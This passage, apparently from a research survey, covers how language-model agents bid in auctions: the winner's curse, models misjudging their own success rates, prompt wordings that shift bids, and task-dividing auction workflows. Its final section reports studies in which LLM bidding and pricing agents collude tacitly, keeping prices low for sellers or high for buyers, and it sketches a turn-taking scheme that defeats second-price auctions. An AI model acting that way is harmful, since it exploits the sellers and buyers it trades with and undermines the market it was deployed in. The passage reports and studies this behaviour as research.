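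Shah and colleagues drew the common value between $20 and $29 and gave each bidder a signal equal to that value plus an error of up to $20 in either direction. The highest signal exceeds the true value by $10 on average with three bidders and by $15 with seven.

GPT-5-mini, which was nearly perfect with private values, made substantial errors here. Its SMAD was 14.8% in the second-price version and 30.2% in the first-price version. The other models did worse, scoring between 27% and 41% in the second-price version and between 54% and 60% in the first-price version. These scores use profits as the benchmark, so they are not comparable with the private-value scores. All five models, like people, made larger errors under first-price rules. GPT-5-mini may have erred because it applied the familiar advice to bid one's value to a signal that was not its value, but the study does not test this.

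The winner's curse grows with the number of bidders, as it does among people. In first-price auctions with four GPT-4o bidders, the winners lost $2.54 on average. With seven, they lost $5.55 on average and none made a profit. In second-price auctions, winners earned an average of $1.30 with four bidders but lost $2.83 with seven. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a separate study of common-value auctions, found the winner's curse in ChatGPT and DeepSeek bidders that received high signals. Seeing the results of earlier auctions made it less severe. GPT-4o, by contrast, did not learn with private values, perhaps because underbidding does not produce visible losses as the curse does.

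A model acting on its own behalf may also have to estimate its value from what it knows about itself. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to predict their chances of completing 93 software tasks. They then calculated the lowest payment each model should accept if it would be paid only for success and would owe $2 for failure. The bids were thus truthful by construction, and any mistake came from the prediction. GPT-5.2 predicted a 63% chance of success on average but succeeded 81% of the time. With no running costs, a model needs a payment of about $1.16 to break even at a 63% chance of success, but only $0.48 at 81%.

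The buyer's maximum price was a random amount up to $1, so GPT-5.2 won 5% of the simulated auctions. It earned $0.006 per task, but would have earned $0.385 if it had known which tasks it could complete. Gemini 3 Pro was overconfident and won 85%. Telling the models how they had performed on other tasks made their predictions more accurate, but average profit across the six models stayed at about $0.08 per task.

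## What changes the bids, and what errors cost a mechanism

The older models seem to underbid to protect a profit margin that the second-price rule already protects. If so, presenting the rule more clearly should move their bids closer to value. *Engineering Simplicity* tests this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Some bidders took part in an ascending clock auction, and others submitted sealed bids after reading a few extra sentences.

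### Replacing the sealed bid with a clock

The clock price rose in steps of $0.50. At each step, the prompt listed the current price and the next one, and the bidder chose whether to stay. Bidders did not learn when their rivals left.

GPT-4o's average deviation from value shrank from −$3.30 to −$0.50, and Gemma's from −$5.30 to −$0.30. Claude and Gemini had less room to improve. Claude's deviation shrank from −$0.50 to −$0.10, and Gemini's from −$1.60 to −$1.20.

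Part of this change may come from the clock auction recording exit prices only for losers, who tend to have lower values. With three values drawn uniformly from $0 to $49, the two lowest average about $18.40, while all three average $24.50. If errors were proportional to value, the average recorded error would fall by a quarter even if the clock didn't make bidding more accurate. That could explain all of Gemini's improvement, but only a small part of GPT-4o's and Gemma's.

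Unlike the people in Berlin, the models improved without being told when rivals dropped out. Seeing a price next to their value may have helped, or answering a yes-or-no question instead of choosing a number, but the experiment does not separate the two. The models improved even without stating the rule of staying in while the price is below value. Claude's exit prices differed from its value by $0.27 on average when its plan stated the rule and by $0.43 when it did not, compared with about $2 for its sealed bids.

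### Adding a few sentences to the rules

A clock with $0.50 steps can require almost 100 questions per bidder, so changing the prompt's wording would require far fewer questions. The most effective wording described two cases: a bidder whose bid is higher than the others wins and pays the second-highest bid, while a bidder whose bid is lower loses and pays nothing. It then explained that the bid determines which case applies, but not the payment. Another prompt stated only the general principle that a bid determines "IF you win, not WHAT you pay". Both prompts reduced the average absolute error in all four models.

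| Added to the sealed-bid prompt | Average error without it | Average error with it |
|---|---|---|
| The win and lose cases | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| All bidders are rational, and all know it | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| What do the others think you will do? | $3.16 | $3.87 |
| What do you expect the others to do? | $3.16 | $3.93 |
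| You are risk-averse | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Worst-case reasoning can discourage overbidding in this auction, but it gives no reason to stop underbidding, which is the more common error. A truthful bid and any bid below value have the same worst result, a profit of zero. Claude, the model most prone to overbidding, improved under this prompt, while GPT-4o and Gemini got worse. Gemma also improved, which this argument does not explain.

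Asking about opponents encourages the model to predict their bids, which a bidder in this auction does not need to do. In one plan, GPT-4o had a value of $33, guessed that the others would bid between $25 and $30, and decided to bid $31. The prompt about rational bidders also mentions opponents, but it asks whether they would all converge on one strategy. Under that prompt, the share of plans that speculated about rivals fell from 28% to 12%.

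The risk-averse persona would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth either $0 or $10. Risk aversion does not change the best bid in this auction, but the persona led the models to bid less. A risk-seeking persona made Claude overbid by $8.40 on average. Giving a bidding agent a cautious or bold persona for other reasons may therefore also change its bids.

The statistical support for the two most helpful prompts is moderate. The improvements have p-values of 0.017 for the two cases and 0.015 for the general principle, but the study tested twenty prompts, and after a correction for that number both have a q-value of 0.068, just above the usual 5% threshold. The harm from the risk-averse persona and from asking what others will do is significant after the same correction, at q = 0.027. None of these four effects is significant in a stricter check that treats each model as a single observation,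 though with only four models this check has little power to detect even an effect that all of them share. The results are therefore better evidence about these four models than about models in general.

A similar sentence helped in another strategy-proof mechanism, deferred acceptance, which assigns students to schools according to their rankings. If a school rejects a student, she moves on to her next choice, so she risks nothing by ranking her favourite first. Telling the models that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" cut the share of school pairs they ranked in the wrong order from 4.2% to 0.2%. Asking them to think one rejection ahead raised the share to 7.8%.

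### Better bids without better reasons

The helpful prompts changed the bids but hardly changed the reasons given in the plans. Models had just read the principle that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay, but a keyword search found it in none of their 600 plans. The share of plans that correctly stated the payment rule fell from 3.9% to 2.8%. The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2% to 43% but barely changed the average error.

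The plans may leave out the principle because they are only about 70 words long and it appears just above them in the prompt. A model could also keep the same reason and change only the amount, since "Bid slightly below my value" fits a bid $3 too low as well as a bid $1 too low. Keyword searches miss paraphrases, but another language model that read a sample of the plans for meaning found an explanation of why truthful bidding is safe in only 2.7% of them, compared with 45% of plans by the stronger models.

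*Engineering Simplicity* estimates that at most 35% of the improvement from the general principle could have come through the stated reasons it measured. Someone testing a prompt therefore has to compare bids with known values instead of relying on the explanations in the plans. The models' understanding may still have changed.

### Describing a sealed bid as a clock

A sealed-bid prompt can also describe the bid as the price at which the bidder automatically drops out of an auction with a rising price clock. People in Berlin watched a clock play out their sealed bids, while the models only read a description of one.

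Shah and colleagues report that this description reduced GPT-4o's SMAD from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but raised Gemini's from 5.0% to 9.3%. In *Engineering Simplicity*, the average error across four models fell from $3.20 to $2.24, which is far from significant after correction (q = 0.59). The papers' conclusions differ largely because Shah and colleagues report each model separately, while *Engineering Simplicity* pools them. In both papers, the description increased Gemini's error and greatly reduced Gemma's.

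Shah and colleagues point out that Gemini was already the closest of their three models to truthful bidding, so it had little room to improve. That would explain why its error didn't fall, but not why it nearly doubled. Claude's result is also less encouraging than its SMAD suggests, because the share of its bids within 2% of value dropped from 28% to 7% as slight underbids replaced a mix of truthful bids and overbids.

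### The "price to win"

Stronger models already bid so well that these prompts can barely improve their bids, but one change of wording made bidding much worse. In the standard wording, the winner pays the second-highest bid. In the new wording, each bidder faces a "price to win", equal to the highest bid among the other players, and a bidder who bids more than this price wins and pays it. The rule is the same, and the new wording arguably makes it clearer that a bidder cannot affect her own price.

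Under this description, Claude Sonnet 5 went from exactly truthful bids to an average error of $8.70, because it derived the first-price bidding formula in its plans. With three bidders, that formula means bidding a third below value, or about $8.17 below on average. The observed error is roughly what we would expect if Sonnet 5 applied the formula to nearly every bid.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini kept bidding truthfully. The four older models showed no clear change. Shah and colleagues note that this kind of description had no reliable effect on people either. Sonnet 5 seems to have relied on the phrase "second-highest bid" to identify the auction.

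Against two truthful rivals with uniform values, a bidder who offers two-thirds of her value loses 7/27, or about 26%, of her expected profit. If all three bidders make this mistake, the one with the highest value still wins, but the seller receives a third less.

### When bidders make different errors

Shah and colleagues ran each model in separate auctions, so they did not measure what happens when different models compete. In a hypothetical auction, Gemma bids for someone who values an item at $40, and Claude bids for someone who values it at $37. If each underbids by its average in the sealed auctions, $5.27 for Gemma and $0.49 for Claude, then Gemma bids $34.73 and Claude bids $36.51. The item goes to the person who values it less, which loses $3 of value, and the price is $34.73 instead of the $37 that truthful bids would produce.

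With these errors, the wrong bidder wins whenever Gemma's client has the higher value by less than $4.78. If the two values are independent and uniform from $0 to $49, this happens in about 9% of auctions. The average loss of value is only about $0.22 per auction, because the wrong bidder wins only when the two values are close. The seller loses much more, as the average price falls almost $3 below the $16.33 that truthful bids would produce.

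If every bidder shaded by the same amount, the price would fall but the winner would stay the same. But even copies of one model do not shade equally in every auction. In one set of runs by Shah and colleagues, GPT-4o's bids under the standard description were $2.89 too low on average, with a standard deviation of about $3.14. With that much variation, one copy could easily outbid another that had a slightly higher value.

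### A correct winner can hide untruthful bids

An auction can pick the right winner even when bids aren't truthful. In the VCG test by Albayaydh and Zhao, the bidder with the highest value won every auction, even with the smaller Llama model, which rarely bid its exact value. The other two bidders had values of only $40 and $65, so even the lowest winning bid, $75, would beat a truthful runner-up by $10.

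The seller's revenue depends on the runner-up's bid, but Albayaydh and Zhao report truthfulness only for winners. Their results therefore cannot show whether sellers would have received the $65 that truthful bidding produces.

Albayaydh and Zhao propose software that sits between agents and checks their messages. It can confirm that nobody saw a bid early, that no bidder changed a bid after committing, and that the auctioneer charged the right price. Checking whether a bid is truthful would also require the bidder's value, which is private in a real auction. A platform could instead test each model beforehand with assigned values, and repeat the test whenever an agent's owner changes the model or the prompt. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a model upgrade could otherwise change bidding behaviour unnoticed.

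### Auctions that divide up a task

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses auctions to decide which agent works on each step of a task. The winner buys the unfinished work, improves it and sells it to the next agent. The last agent collects the reward, and earlier agents receive part of it through the resale prices.

Language models carry out the tasks in this system, but small, specially trained neural networks choose the bids. Gemp and colleagues used separate networks because language models misjudge their own costs and chances of success, as Fradkin and Krishnan had found. In the second-price versions, the program sets each bid equal to the network's estimate of value. These bids are therefore truthful by design, and the experiment shows that truthfulness alone is not enough.

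The buyer pays the second-highest bid, but the earlier agent needs to receive the full value of its work to have the right incentives. In one version, the platform pays the difference. When a step in a simulated translation chain had only one possible buyer, that buyer paid nothing and the platform contributed $0.88 towards a task worth $1. In another version, the seller receives only what the buyer pays. If there is only one buyer, the seller receives nothing, earlier agents cannot cover their costs, and the whole chain collapses. Adding exact copies of every agent would make the two highest bids equal, but it would also reduce the winner's profit to zero, so no agent would have a reason to take part.

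Gemp and colleagues therefore chose first-price auctions for their larger experiments, although these also collapse when a step has only one buyer. In a simulated market for news and research, the system completed 73.4% of tasks, compared with 48.4% for a single controller using the same language model. But the result depended on how the bidding networks learned to shade their bids, and with a different training method the success rate was 40%. The first-price rule removed the need for a subsidy but made the system depend on skilful bidding, which second-price auctions are supposed to avoid.

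### Repeated auctions and collusion

The proof that truthful bidding is dominant covers a single auction. When the same bidders meet repeatedly, a bid in one auction can influence how rivals bid in later ones. Suppose two bidders each value an item at $30 in every round. If both bid truthfully, the price is always $30 and neither makes a profit. They could instead take turns winning, with one bidding $30 and the other bidding zero. The winner then pays nothing, and each bidder earns $15 per round on average.

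The second-price rule helps protect this arrangement. The bidder whose turn it is to lose would have to bid at least $30 to have a chance of winning, and would then pay $30 for an item worth $30 to her. In a first-price auction, the designated winner has to bid low to make a profit, so her partner can win the item by bidding a cent more. A model that bids truthfully in a single auction might therefore learn to take turns in a long series.

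Evidence on language models comes mainly from other kinds of repeated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 bidders with the same value, v, compete in 300 first-price auctions. The bidders could not communicate, but after each auction they learned whether they had won and what bid would have been enough to win. In a single auction, competition should push both bids up to v and leave no profit.

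Both versions of the prompt asked for the highest long-run profit, and each added a true statement. The first said that lower bids lead to lower payments and thus higher profits, and the second said that higher bids make winning more likely. Bidders earned an average of 0.115v per round with the first prompt and 0.006v with the second, where v is the item's value. One of the two bidders always won the item, so the seller received whatever value the bidders did not keep as profit, which was about 77% with the first prompt and almost 99% with the second.

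Low bids alone do not prove collusion, because two bidders might shade out of habit and fail to exploit each other. Fish and colleagues have stronger evidence from a related experiment in which models set prices for competing products. When the researchers replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars, its prices rose. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, still charged an average of $1.79, compared with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of $1.92.

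In a small pilot, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found collusive prices between GPT-6-Luna agents in three of five similar markets. In the other two, prices stayed above even the monopoly level, which suggests poor pricing more than cooperation. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences between agents generally weaken collusion, although a larger model can sometimes lead a smaller one to high prices. Mixing models could make collusion harder to sustain, but it could also send more items to the wrong bidder. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studied repeated Dutch auctions in which agents decide when to accept a payout posted by a platform. Models colluded in small groups but returned to competitive behaviour as the number of bidders grew.
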